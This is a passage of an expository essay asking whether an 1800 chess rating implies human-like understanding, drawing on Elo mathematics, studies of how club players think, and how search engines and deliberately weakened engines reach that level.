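# Does playing chess at about 1800 Elo show a human-like understanding of the game?

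## What a rating of 1800 measures, and what "understanding" could mean

Chess organisations estimate how well someone plays from game results and express it as a single number, the Elo rating. A rating of 1800 indicates a strong club player. Other players assume that a person with this rating knows the rules, keeps track of the board, notices a pin or an exposed king, and thinks a few moves ahead in a familiar way.

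People now draw the same conclusion about computer programs. The simplest version of the argument is that a program that scores like an 1800-rated human must understand chess as that human does. In 2023, for instance, reports that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) played at about 1800 led some readers to conclude that it must contain a model of the board. The strength of the argument depends partly on what the rating measures and partly on how else a player could reach it.

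### From results to a number

The system rests on a formula for the expected score in a game, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give it as follows for a player with rating $R$ against an opponent with rating $R_i$:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R - R_i)/400}}$$

Suppose a player rated 1800 meets one rated 1600. The difference is 200, so the exponent is −0.5. Since $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 such games, the stronger player should score about 76 points. That total could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

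After a game or a tournament the organisation corrects the rating:

$$R' = R + K(S - E)$$

Here $S$ is the player's actual score, $E$ is the sum of the expected scores, and $K$ sets how fast the rating changes. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, sets $K$ at 20 for most adults below 2400. Our 1800 player therefore gains 4.8 points for beating the 1600 player, loses 5.2 for a draw and loses 15.2 for a defeat. US Chess, the American federation, lowers $K$ as a player's record grows, but at 1800 it counts even a very long record as about 22 games, which leaves $K$ near 29 in a five-round tournament.

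A chess rating is a noisy estimate of a player's strength. In *US Chess Ratings Workshop*, Glickman (2024) gives the example of an invented player who enters eight tournaments in three years. He calculates a performance rating for each tournament, which is the rating at which the player's expected score would have equalled the actual score. The eight performance ratings average 1810 and range from 1520 to 1946.

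The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same. FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary in its regulations. A rating of 1800 therefore has meaning only within a particular group of players at a particular time.

### What 1800 means among people

In the American system, ratings from 1800 to 1999 are Class A, one step below Expert and two below Master, according to the University at Buffalo lecture notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). US Chess' *USCF Ratings Distribution Charts* (2004) put 1800 above 87.6% of all members and 83.8% of non-scholastic members. These figures are old, but they suggest that an 1800 player is in roughly the top eighth of a federation that includes many children and beginners.

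A player with the same rating can rank quite differently in other groups of players. In the forum thread *Chess rating distribution*, a Lichess user rated about 1770 learned that this was better than 78.7% of active players at rapid time controls. ChessTV's *United States Chess Federation* counts active American players on FIDE's list, and about 57% of those who have a rating are below 1800. An 1800 player is only somewhat above the middle of that group, partly because FIDE publishes no rating under 1400.

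Lichess' *Chess rating systems* attributes such gaps to differences in the formulas organisations use and the players they rate. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a successor to Elo's method that also tracks each rating's uncertainty and volatility. Everyone on Lichess starts at 1500, and the median rating stays close to that. FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating from at least five games, plus two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800.

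Federations do publish conversions. For FIDE ratings up to 2000, Glickman and Doan give

$$\text{US rating} = -1073 + 1.5667 \times \text{FIDE rating}$$

so that a FIDE rating of 1800 becomes about 1747 in the United States. Even this holds only for ratings after 1 March 2024. On that day FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, as US Chess recorded. A player at 1800 went to bed and woke up at 1880, knowing no more chess than before. Working backwards, an 1800 under the new scale corresponds to about 1667 under the old one. American ratings drift too: Glickman (2026), in *Ratings Committee Report*, finds their general level still below the federation's target, which is roughly the level of late 1997.

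A claim that a program "plays at 1800" is incomplete without the rating pool and the date. Differences of 50 or 100 points between such claims may be due entirely to the choice of scale.

### What the number leaves out

An engine is a program built to play chess, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. Engines usually rely on search, examining possible continuations before choosing a move. Search depth is counted in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. Engines measure how good a position is, and how much a move loses, in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

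Engine analysis can show differences in play that a game's result hides. Suppose two players each make 45 moves. The first loses a fifth of a pawn on every move. The second plays 44 perfect moves and then leaves the queen, usually counted as nine pawns, where the opponent can take it without losing anything in return. Both have lost 900 centipawns, an average of 20 per move. But by another measure in the University at Buffalo notes, the number of errors of a quarter of a pawn or more, the first player has made none and the second has made one. Two players this different could have the same rating if they scored the same total against the same opposition.

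A rating also doesn't show how often a program attempts illegal moves. The update rule uses only whether a game was won, drawn or lost, so an illegal move affects the rating only through how the organiser handles it. One organiser may forfeit the program immediately, while another may let it try again, and the same program will then earn two different ratings.

A rating also doesn't carry over well from one kind of opponent to another. DeepMind trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's estimates of winning chances, then let it play without search. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a critical blog post, compares the network's two Lichess ratings. The network reached 2299 against opponents that were nearly all other programs, and 2895 over about 150 games in which it accepted only human challengers. The gap between these two ratings of the same network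 is 596 points, enough for the expected-score formula to predict a score of about 97% for the higher-rated player.

There are several possible explanations for why the network's rating was higher against people than against programs. People resign hopeless positions, whereas programs play on, and this network sometimes failed to finish off a won game because it could not distinguish one winning move from another. A player rated about 2150 who looked at its games also thought that other programs punished its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people did. The people who choose to play programs may also be unrepresentative of human players. One of the developers replied under the post that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at fast chess and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans. These results are good evidence for the higher rating, but they don't show that the lower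 one is wrong.

The Elo formula fits humans and engines differently. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg tested it on about 2.1 million games between humans rated at least 2000 and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. Having the white pieces was worth a similar amount to both groups, about 35 points for humans and 39 for engines. But when the players' ratings were far apart, human underdogs did better than the formula predicts and engine underdogs did worse. The effects are modest, and neither sample includes ratings as low as 1800, but they show that the same rating gap can correspond to somewhat different results among humans and among engines.

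### Cycles

The Elo formula assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. With real players, C may instead tend to beat A, for example because C's favourite opening is one that A handles badly. Such a loop is called non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for loops in the results of human games. Their databases, from Lichess and the older Free Internet Chess Server, hold over a billion games, and they sampled 120,000 for each month of Lichess play. They sorted the players into rating bands and averaged the results between each pair of bands over both colours. They then counted the loops, which are triples where band A came out ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. In every year they examined, loops were most common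 between about 1300 and 1700 and less common above and below that range.

So 1800 lies just past the thickest part. It is less clear how strong this evidence is. The loops are between rating bands, not individuals, and averaging over each band probably hides most of the personal mismatches that players complain about. Neighbouring bands also score close to 50% against each other, so chance alone can reverse some results. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used the score that the Elo formula predicts, which can never produce a loop. Games are scarcest at the two ends of the scale, so part of the thinning there may come from the method. Still, the finding gives some reason to think that a single number describes club-level chess less well than it describes chess at the top.

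### Four senses of understanding

The other half of the inference is vaguer. "Human-like understanding" of chess can mean at least four things.

The most modest sense of understanding is board tracking, which means knowing where the pieces are and which moves are legal. How hard this is depends on the notation the player receives. PGN, the usual notation for whole games, lists the moves in order, as in `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`, so the player has to work out where the pieces now stand. FEN describes a single position square by square, so the player doesn't have to reconstruct it, although it omits the earlier positions needed to claim a draw by repetition. Legal play from a long PGN is therefore better evidence of board tracking than legal play from a FEN.

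Another possible meaning of understanding is having shared concepts, which means representing and using the ideas that people use. Examples are pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing something more valuable behind it, forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and king safety. If a program stores the fact that a knight is pinned, but its moves never depend on that fact, it does not have the concept in this sense.

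A player shows a human error pattern if it makes the same mistakes in the same positions as people of the same rating. This claim is only about behaviour, so anyone with enough games can check it without examining how the program works.

The most demanding sense is human process: reaching a move by steps like those a person takes.

A player or program can easily have some of these abilities without the others: tracking the board, using chess concepts, making human mistakes and thinking as a person does. The code that rejects illegal moves on a chess website tracks every piece perfectly but doesn't evaluate which side is better. A club player who forgets where a bishop is while playing blindfold still has the concepts and still thinks like a person. An engine may give weight to king safety and never make an amateur's mistake. A program trained on millions of amateur games to predict an amateur's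 move might blunder exactly as amateurs do, yet choose its moves through a single pass of arithmetic unlike human thinking.

### The inference as a bet

It helps to write the argument as a matter of odds. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a player has human-like understanding in one chosen sense, and let $R$ be the fact that it reaches 1800. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\neg H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \neg H)}$$

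The left side gives the posterior odds, the odds on $H$ after we learn the rating. The first fraction on the right gives the prior odds, before we learn it. The second is the chance of reaching 1800 with human-like understanding divided by the chance of reaching that rating without it, and only this fraction depends on the rating.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose "understanding" means sharing the concepts that human players usually have, and we are undecided about whether a particular human club member has them, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that one in ten people with these concepts reach 1800, compared with one in ten thousand people without them. Someone with the concepts is then 1000 times as likely to reach 1800, so learning that the club member has done so raises the odds to 1000 to 1. The second probability is tiny because a person could hardly memorise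 enough positions or calculate enough lines to make up for lacking the concepts.

The University at Buffalo notes plot a scaled version of average centipawn loss against Elo rating for human data from 2010 to 2019, and the averages lie almost on a straight line ($R^2$ of 0.986). Among people, a rating is therefore a good guide to the typical quality of moves as well as to results. This relationship holds because people are built alike, and the Elo formula doesn't guarantee it for other kinds of players.

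For a program of unknown construction, the odds that it has human concepts again start at 1 to 1. The program may search millions of positions, have an enormous memory, or have been trained on another engine's evaluations. If half of the programs with human concepts reach 1800, and a quarter of those without them do, then a rating of 1800 doubles the odds to 2 to 1. Starting odds of 1 to 9 would become 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. In the limiting case, a table that stored a good reply for every position, like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined for conversation, would certainly reach 1800 without any concepts.

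The estimate of a quarter is also much less certain than the estimate of one in ten thousand. One could in principle survey club players, but there is no natural population of programs to sample, and the figure depends on which programs people choose to build.

A rating of 1800 supports some of the four senses of understanding more than others. It is hard to see how a program could play whole games at that level from a list of moves, with no help avoiding illegal ones, unless it tracked where the pieces stood. If the chance of reaching 1800 were 0.5 with board tracking and 0.005 without it, the likelihood ratio would be 100, enough to raise even the sceptic's probability from 10% to about 92%. For human process, the ratio may be below 1. Engines now have ratings above 3600, some 700 points higher than any person has achieved, so programs can play very well by inhuman methods. If a program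 that thinks as people do is less likely to reach 1800 than one that does not, then reaching 1800 counts slightly against a human process.

More detailed evidence than game results would help. Suppose a program makes the same blunders as 1800-rated people in the same positions. A program that merely matched their strength would seldom do that by accident, so the likelihood ratio for a human error pattern would be large, even though the program's rating would be the same.

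## The standard of comparison: how human club players see and think

Whether a program resembles an 1800-rated person depends on what such a person does at the board. Psychologists have studied chess players for more than a century, mostly to find out what separates masters from everyone else. Club players usually serve as the weaker comparison group, so we know less about them than about masters.

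### Thinking aloud

The classic work is de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), which first appeared in Dutch in 1946. Between 1938 and 1943 de Groot, then a psychology student and a strong player, showed people, including two world champions, an unfamiliar position from a real game. He asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament and to say everything they thought as they did so.

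De Groot found that grandmasters calculated about as deeply as experts, although he had expected the best players to calculate deeper. In one position, the deepest line each player examined averaged 6.8 plies for five grandmasters and 6.6 for five experts. The grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 first moves and the experts 3.4. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, while all five experts chose moves that gave up the win. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters knew from experience where to look, so they spent their calculations on better moves.

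Ten people are a small sample, and all of them were probably stronger than 1800. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave the same position to 48 Swiss players in four groups of twelve, two of which lie on either side of 1800:

| Group | Mean rating | Mean depth (plies) | Positions examined | First moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 5.0 | 58.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 2101 | 4.6 | 58.3 | 4.8 |
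| Class A | 1903 | 3.7 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 1699 | 2.9 | 33.9 | 4.8 |

A player near 1800 therefore looks a little over three plies ahead on average and examines a few dozen positions in total. Class A players examined about as many positions as masters did, but spread them over twice as many first moves. Individuals varied widely. One Class A player looked at only four positions, and another followed a single line for 23 plies, further than any master did. With groups this small, the differences in depth and in number of first moves were statistically reliable only between the masters and one of the two weaker groups.

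### Five seconds at the board

If strong players know where to look, their advantage should appear within seconds. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested this on a master, a Class A player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. In middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four.

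Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces of real positions at random over the board. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. This means the master remembered real positions well because they contained arrangements he already knew, not because he had a better memory in general.

Chase and Simon called these arrangements chunks, and they used pauses to find where one ended and the next began. In a second task the players copied a position that stayed in view, and could glance at it as often as they liked. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds. They tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares or be of the same colour and type. Such relations were not much more common than chance between pieces placed just before and just after a new glance. The memory task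 showed a similar split between pieces placed less than about two seconds apart and those placed after longer pauses. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

In their theory, short-term memory holds only a few labels, each pointing to a pattern in long-term memory. Someone who knows larger patterns can therefore remember more pieces with the same number of labels. Recognising a pattern also brings good moves to mind, which would explain de Groot's result.

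One prediction failed in the original experiment. If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, all three players should have recalled equally many from the middlegame positions, but the master averaged 7.7, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon showed players from Class A to grandmaster up to five positions in a row, and the strong players recalled more pieces than the theory allowed. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* adds that distracting tasks disturb masters' recall much less than they should if they held the positions entirely in short-term memory. Gobet and Simon's *Expert Chess Memory* (1998) did confirm the two-second boundary, although its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 experiment. Gobet and Simon's revised theory adds templates, which are large familiar patterns with open slots for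 the details that vary from game to game.

Later research, including work by Gobet and Simon, also corrected the result for random positions. It found that masters recall them slightly better than weaker players do, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Chase and Simon tested only three people, so they were unlikely to detect such a small difference. One likely reason for the difference is that a random board contains a few familiar fragments by chance, and a master knows more fragments.

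### How much calculation matters

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this research had made too little of calculation. According to Gobet, Holding argued that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a difference in search depth, and pointed to data from Neil Charness, whose players, rated from 1284 to 2004, searched about half a ply deeper for every 200 rating points. Gobet's own Swiss data give about 0.6 of a ply. The increase may stop near the top, since players rated around 2200 searched more than an international master and a grandmaster in a study by Pertti Saariluoma. But the difficulty of the position matters too. Campitelli and Gobet found a strong effect of skill on both the depth and the amount of search in complex positions.

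Studies of chess played with less thinking time give mixed evidence on whether strong players' skill comes mainly from calculation. Gobet cites studies of speed chess and simultaneous exhibitions in which experts' play suffered little, which suggests that it doesn't. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies, in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves when they had more time.

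*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, because planning depth is hard to estimate from moves in a game as complex as chess. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves. The model searches ahead, scores positions by simple features and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a person does when their attention lapses. Over five sessions, 30 participants gained about 90 Elo points. According to the model, 36 of these came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer oversights, with no improvement in how people weighed the features. This is good evidence that practice can deepen planning, but four-in-a-row has far fewer hidden patterns to learn than chess.

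Pattern theorists reply that recognition makes deeper search possible. Gobet argues that familiar patterns bring moves to mind without effort and also help a player judge when to stop searching. His example is the Class A player with the 23-ply line, who perhaps couldn't judge the positions along the way and so kept going until a very simple endgame. In his data, ratings explained 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and 18% after he controlled for how much each player searched. Van Opheusden and colleagues, on the search side of the debate, reach a similar view. Their experienced players were better at reconstructing the features that matter in the game, which may let them evaluate more positions in the same time.

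I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, at least for club players.

Both camps expect a player rated near 1800 to recognise familiar patterns and calculate a few plies from them. They disagree mainly about which ability contributes more to improvement.

### Where the time goes

Russek and colleagues also used 12.5 million Lichess games to measure when players stop to think. For each position, they compared Stockfish's best move from a one-ply search with its best move from a search of about fifteen plies. They used the difference in winning chances between the two moves to estimate the benefit of thinking in that position. Players took longer when the benefit was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when deeper search raised the winning chances by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. The link was stronger among higher-rated players.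 A one-ply engine search only roughly approximates a person's first impression, but the result held under several other measures of the benefit.

Players also take longer over close choices. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that Lichess blitz players rated 2000 or more thought longest when the best move was only about 10 centipawns better than the alternatives, and decided faster when one move was clearly best.

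### How players near 1800 go wrong

The best large-scale evidence on human mistakes comes from endgames. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) analyzes 24.6 million decisions from the Free Internet Chess Server in positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all such positions, so the paper can define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, assuming perfect play afterwards. Its analyses of the clock use games with three minutes per player.

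They measured the danger of a position by its blunder potential $\beta$, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple formula comes close to the observed error rates:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

Here $c$ is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given safe move than a given blunder. The best-fitting $c$ was about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for a separate set of elite tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%.

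Stronger players blundered less overall, but the position mattered more than the rating. An 1800 player blundered more often than a 1200 player whose position had a blunder potential 0.2 lower (0.4 rather than 0.6, for example). The error rate was nearly flat until about the last ten seconds on the clock, when it rose steeply. When the researchers tried to predict whether a player had blundered, in a sample where half the cases were blunders, features of the position gave 75% accuracy, the players' ratings 55% and the remaining time 53%.

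Anderson and colleagues found that a player's rating predicted blunders better once they held the exact position fixed, with an average accuracy of 62%. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples shown, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so a deliberate gamble doesn't explain the errors.

Players who spent longer on a move also blundered more, even in the same position. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports a similar pattern among professionals. This is consistent with the finding that extra time helps, because a long think is often a sign that the player doesn't know what to do.

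These figures give only a limited picture of the 1800 player. They cover endgames, many of them played very fast, and 1800 was near the top of the server's main rating range. Mistakes in a crowded middlegame may follow different patterns.

Club players almost never attempt an illegal move, even in a bizarre position, because the rules for moving a knight are the same wherever the other pieces stand. The exceptions tend to be oversights, such as missing a check in a time scramble. The evidence for this is ordinary tournament experience, since online servers refuse illegal moves and their game records contain none.

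### What a human-like player should show

The standard for board tracking is that club players who can see the board almost always make legal moves, in unfamiliar positions as much as in common openings. A program that receives only a list of moves is closer to a person playing blindfold, which is much harder. Alfred Binet, whose 1894 study de Groot summarises, found that blindfold players generally keep reconstructing the board instead of holding a complete picture of it in mind. An occasional misplaced piece late in a long game would therefore be quite a human mistake.

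A player that shares human players' concepts should treat a pawn chain or a castled king as a unit, and these units should influence which moves it considers. Its play should probably get worse, but remain legal, when familiar patterns disappear. The recall experiments only suggest this, because they measured memory and not the quality of play.

To show a human error pattern, a program must make more mistakes in the same positions where people do, and the increase must be roughly proportional to theirs. Positions where stronger players do worse than weaker ones are an especially good test, because a program that blundered at random would not be expected to reproduce that pattern. Models trained to predict human moves are designed to match people in this way.

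A player who chose moves as humans do would consider a handful of first moves, follow lines about three plies deep, and examine a few dozen positions in all, spending more time where a second look could change the decision. The player would also recognize patterns quickly. Chase and Simon point out that this recognition is so fast that players probably can't observe it in themselves, so even a full think-aloud record leaves out part of how a person finds a move.

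## Programs whose workings are fully known: search, weakened engines and lookup tables

Programmers wrote down every step that a conventional chess program follows, so if such a program reaches 1800, anyone can check which kinds of understanding it has. Psychologists, by contrast, have to infer a club player's thinking from speech, pauses and mistakes.

In 1958 the computer chess pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Their own program, NSS, started from goals that a chess teacher would recognise, such as keeping the material balance and controlling the centre, and considered only moves that served them. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. No computer beat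 a reigning champion in a match until 1997, and the programs that led to that win worked quite differently from NSS.

### Chess 4.x

The first program to win tournaments against people was Chess, which David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote at Northwestern University. Early versions examined only a few plausible moves, much as a person does. In 1973 Slate and Atkin made the program examine every legal move to a fixed depth instead.

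Its results soon improved. In 1976 Chess 4.5 entered the Class B section of a Californian tournament, for players rated 1600 to 1799, and won all five of its games. Early the next year the program won the Minnesota Open with five wins and a loss. In 1978 version 4.7 played David Levy, an international master rated 2380, who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the match 4.5 to 1.5, but *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) lists his one defeat as the first game a master lost to a computer.

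Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives a later estimate of 2120, plus or minus 490 points, based on the quality of the program's moves in that match. Even so, the tournament results leave little doubt that the program had passed 1800.

### Choosing a move by search

A program of this kind has three parts. The first stores the position and generates the legal moves, so the program does track the board. The second, the evaluation, turns a position into a number. The third is the search.

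The simplest evaluation only counts material, with 100 centipawns for a pawn, about 300 for a knight or bishop, 500 for a rook and 900 for a queen. Suppose that material is level, White has three possible moves, and Black has thirty replies to each. The program searches two plies:

- White's knight takes an undefended pawn. Black has no way to win anything back, so even Black's best reply leaves White at +100.
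- White's queen takes a rook that a pawn defends. White is briefly at +500, but the first reply the program examines is the pawn taking the queen, which leaves White at −400.
- White makes a quiet move. The first reply examined leaves material level, at 0.

Minimax is the rule that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Each of White's moves is worth whatever remains after Black's best reply, and White plays the move with the highest value. Here White takes the pawn.

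Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice with less work. Once the program has searched the first move, White is sure of at least +100. When it finds a reply to the queen move that leads to −400, it can skip the other 29 replies, because Black can already hold White to a score below +100. It also rejects the quiet move after a single reply, so it evaluates 32 positions instead of 90. In longer searches it keeps two limits, alpha for the score White is already sure of and beta for the corresponding limit for Black, and abandons any line that falls outside them.

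The reduction grows quickly with depth. If each position has $\ell$ legal moves and the program tries the best ones first, a search of $d$ plies examines roughly $(\sqrt{\ell})^d$ positions instead of $\ell^d$. Regan puts $\ell$ at 30 to 40 in typical positions. With 36 moves, a six-ply search examines about 47,000 positions instead of about 2.2 billion.

The program in this example avoided a losing capture without having a concept of a defended piece. It can avoid pins and carry out forks in the same way, because the lines of play that contain them end with material lost or won. Someone who saw only its moves might credit it with concepts that are not in its code.

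Real programs contain some human chess concepts. Their evaluations add or subtract centipawns for passed pawns, mobility and the shelter around the king. A program with a king-safety term shares that concept with human players in a limited but real sense, because it computes a value for king safety and its moves depend on that value. But a program can reach 1800 without many such terms.

### The horizon

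A search has to stop somewhere, and the program ignores anything that happens even one ply later. This causes mistakes known as the horizon effect. Regan gives a position in which White has a queen, a bishop and a knight against a queen and a rook. At one point White can play `1. Qxb1+ Kxb1 2. Nc3+ Kc2 3. Nxe2`. The queen takes the rook with check, the king recaptures, and the knight then attacks the king and the black queen together and takes the queen on the next move.

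After these five plies Black has only a king, while White has a bishop and a knight and a score of at least +600. Many programs extend their search past the normal depth until the checks and captures run out, but that doesn't help here because neither king is in check and Black has no captures. Black now plays `3...Kd3`, attacking both pieces. White can save only one, and neither a lone bishop nor a lone knight can force checkmate, so the game is a draw.

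A program that only counts material must search eight plies to reach the capture. White can first give as many as eight checks without repeating a position, which delays the capture by sixteen plies, so even a much deeper search can make the same mistake.

A club player might also miss the king move, but would have some chance of recognising the double attack on sight. The material count doesn't change until the search is deep enough to include the capture. A plain search program therefore has an unusual pattern of errors. It never loses a piece to a trick that fits within its search depth, though people near 1800 sometimes do, and it can go badly wrong when the trick runs just past that depth, even in positions that look simple to a person.

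### How much depth makes 1800

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, measured how much an extra ply of search improves play by matching versions of Belle against each other at different depths. Regan reports a steady gain of about 200 rating points per ply at single-digit depths. In a follow-up, Condon and Thompson found smaller gains beyond seven plies.

Belle searched about eight plies in tournament games and earned a provisional rating just above 2200 in the early 1980s. Searching two plies fewer would lower its rating by about 400 points, so a rating of 1800 corresponds to a search of about six plies. The estimate could easily be off by a ply, since the 400-point figure comes from games between two versions of one program, which may exaggerate the benefit of depth against other opponents.

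In Gobet's Swiss data, club players rated near 1800 looked a little over three plies ahead and examined a few dozen positions. The program has to search about twice as deep and, even with good pruning, examine something like a thousand times as many positions. People can search less because they have more chess knowledge, and a program with little knowledge can reach the same rating by searching more.

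More search time can also raise a program's rating without changing its knowledge. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Crafty, a 1996 chess engine, on a 1995 PC. It played at about 2000 with one second per move and 2400 with ten, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro*. If the trend continues below one second, Crafty would play at 1800 with about a third of a second per move. It would use the same evaluation, and so the same chess concepts, at all three ratings.

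Researchers long disagreed about how far search depth could replace chess knowledge. *Computer Chess and Search* treats the 1980 world championship as strong evidence for depth, because Belle convincingly won a playoff against Chaos, one of the last programs that searched selectively. Hans Berliner's group concluded in 1990 that small increases in depth couldn't close a gap in knowledge and wouldn't produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The developers of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected that searching 14 or 15 plies plus extensions would give a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue ended up between the two predictions. The dispute was about world championship strength, but the evidence from Chess 4.x and Belle is that depth is enough to play at 1800.

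Today's engines search more selectively. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked a programmers' forum whether Thompson's figures still held, and one reply estimated that an extra ply adds only about 50 points because modern searches skip so many moves. Stockfish considers an average of about 1.5 moves per ply at great depth, and its developers acknowledge that it can overlook short checkmates that a full search would find. This selectivity resembles a person's habit of ignoring most moves, but it comes from pruning rules, and the engine still searches millions of positions.

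### Strong engines with a handicap

Today, a program that plays at 1800 is often a much stronger engine that has been deliberately weakened. Stockfish, for example, has a Skill Level setting that reduces its strength. According to its documentation, at reduced levels the engine scores several candidate moves instead of concentrating on the best one, and sometimes plays an inferior candidate.

Users can also set a rating directly, from 1320 to 3190, according to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*. The program converts this rating into a Skill Level, which can be fractional. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, explains that the original conversion was based on games tied to one engine rated about 2000 on CCRL, a list that rates engines against each other. VandeVondele called that link "a bit weak" and said the aim was mostly internal consistency. A setting of 1800 is therefore an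 estimate of strength on an engine list, at one particular speed of play.

The weakened engine still tracks the board perfectly and has whatever concepts the full engine has. Unlike a person, it usually errs because a random number makes it play a worse move than the best one it found. Its errors only partly overlap with those of club players, and programs that learn from human games match people's moves more often.

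### "Elo World"

Tom Murphy took the idea of weakened play much further in "Elo World", a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019*. SIGBOVIK is a humorous conference, but Murphy ran a real tournament with dozens of programs, many of them absurd, in which every pair played more than 400 games. One program chose moves that put its pieces on squares of its own colour. Another moved everything towards the enemy king. To fill the gap in strength between these programs and proper engines, Murphy mixed Stockfish with random play. Before each move, the program drew a random number to decide whether to play Stockfish's move or a random legal move.

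| Player | Rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Stockfish choosing the move it considers worst | 189 |
| Random legal moves | 439 |
| Stockfish guessing which piece stands on each occupied square | 489 |
| The move that leaves the opponent fewest legal moves | 597 |
| Chessmaster for a 1980s games console, lowest level | 776 |
| Stockfish, half of its moves random | 976 |
| Stockfish, 1 move in 4 random | 1278 |
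| Stockfish, 1 move in 8 random | 1690 |
| Stockfish, 1 move in 16 random | 2020 |
| Stockfish, 1 move in 32 random | 2262 |
| Stockfish, no random moves | 2644 |

The guessing player receives only a map of occupied squares. A neural network guesses which pieces are on them, and Stockfish then moves as if the guess were correct. The player keeps nearly all of Stockfish's ability, yet its rating falls to within 50 points of random play. Playing strength therefore depends heavily on board tracking, which supports the earlier argument that a high rating is good evidence of it.

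The player that restricts its opponent's moves is relevant to whether programs share human chess concepts. Murphy points out that its single rule covers several chess principles. Capturing a piece removes that piece's moves, and a pin or a check also reduces the opponent's choices. The program will therefore pin pieces quite often, although its code only counts legal moves.

Suppose an engine has a 5% chance of playing a random move each turn. In a typical 40-move game, it plays 38 excellent moves and two random ones, either of which may lose the game. In about 13% of such games ($0.95^{40}$), it plays no random moves and so performs at full strength throughout. Interpolating between the ratings in the table puts this engine at about 2100. A rating of 1800 corresponds to about one random move in ten, or four per game.

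The formula that Anderson and colleagues fitted to amateurs' endgames can help distinguish this engine from a person. If the engine plays perfectly apart from one random move in ten, it blunders 5% of the time when half the legal moves are blunders and 9% of the time when nine in ten are. The amateurs' rates were about 6% and 38%. Even if the engine and a person have the same rating, they blunder at similar rates in the easier positions but at very different rates in the dangerous ones.

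Murphy's ratings apply only within his own pool of players. Full-strength Stockfish is rated only 2644 there. Many human grandmasters have higher FIDE ratings, although Stockfish would beat them easily. One contributor to the discussion *chess elo of random play* notes that the ratings of weak players depend on which opponents fill the gaps between players in the pool. People rated 400 to 500 on chess servers know how the pieces move and can capture undefended ones, so they would probably easily beat a program that plays random moves, even though its rating in Murphy's tournament was about the same as theirs.

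Another contributor to the same discussion suggests an engine that tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to play like Stockfish or like the version that seeks the worst move. Against club players, it would win nearly every game it played like Stockfish and lose nearly all the others. It would score about 50% against each opponent, so its rating would drift towards the average of its opponents' ratings. In a club where everyone is rated 1800, it would be rated 1800 without playing any game at that level.

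### Tables of perfect play

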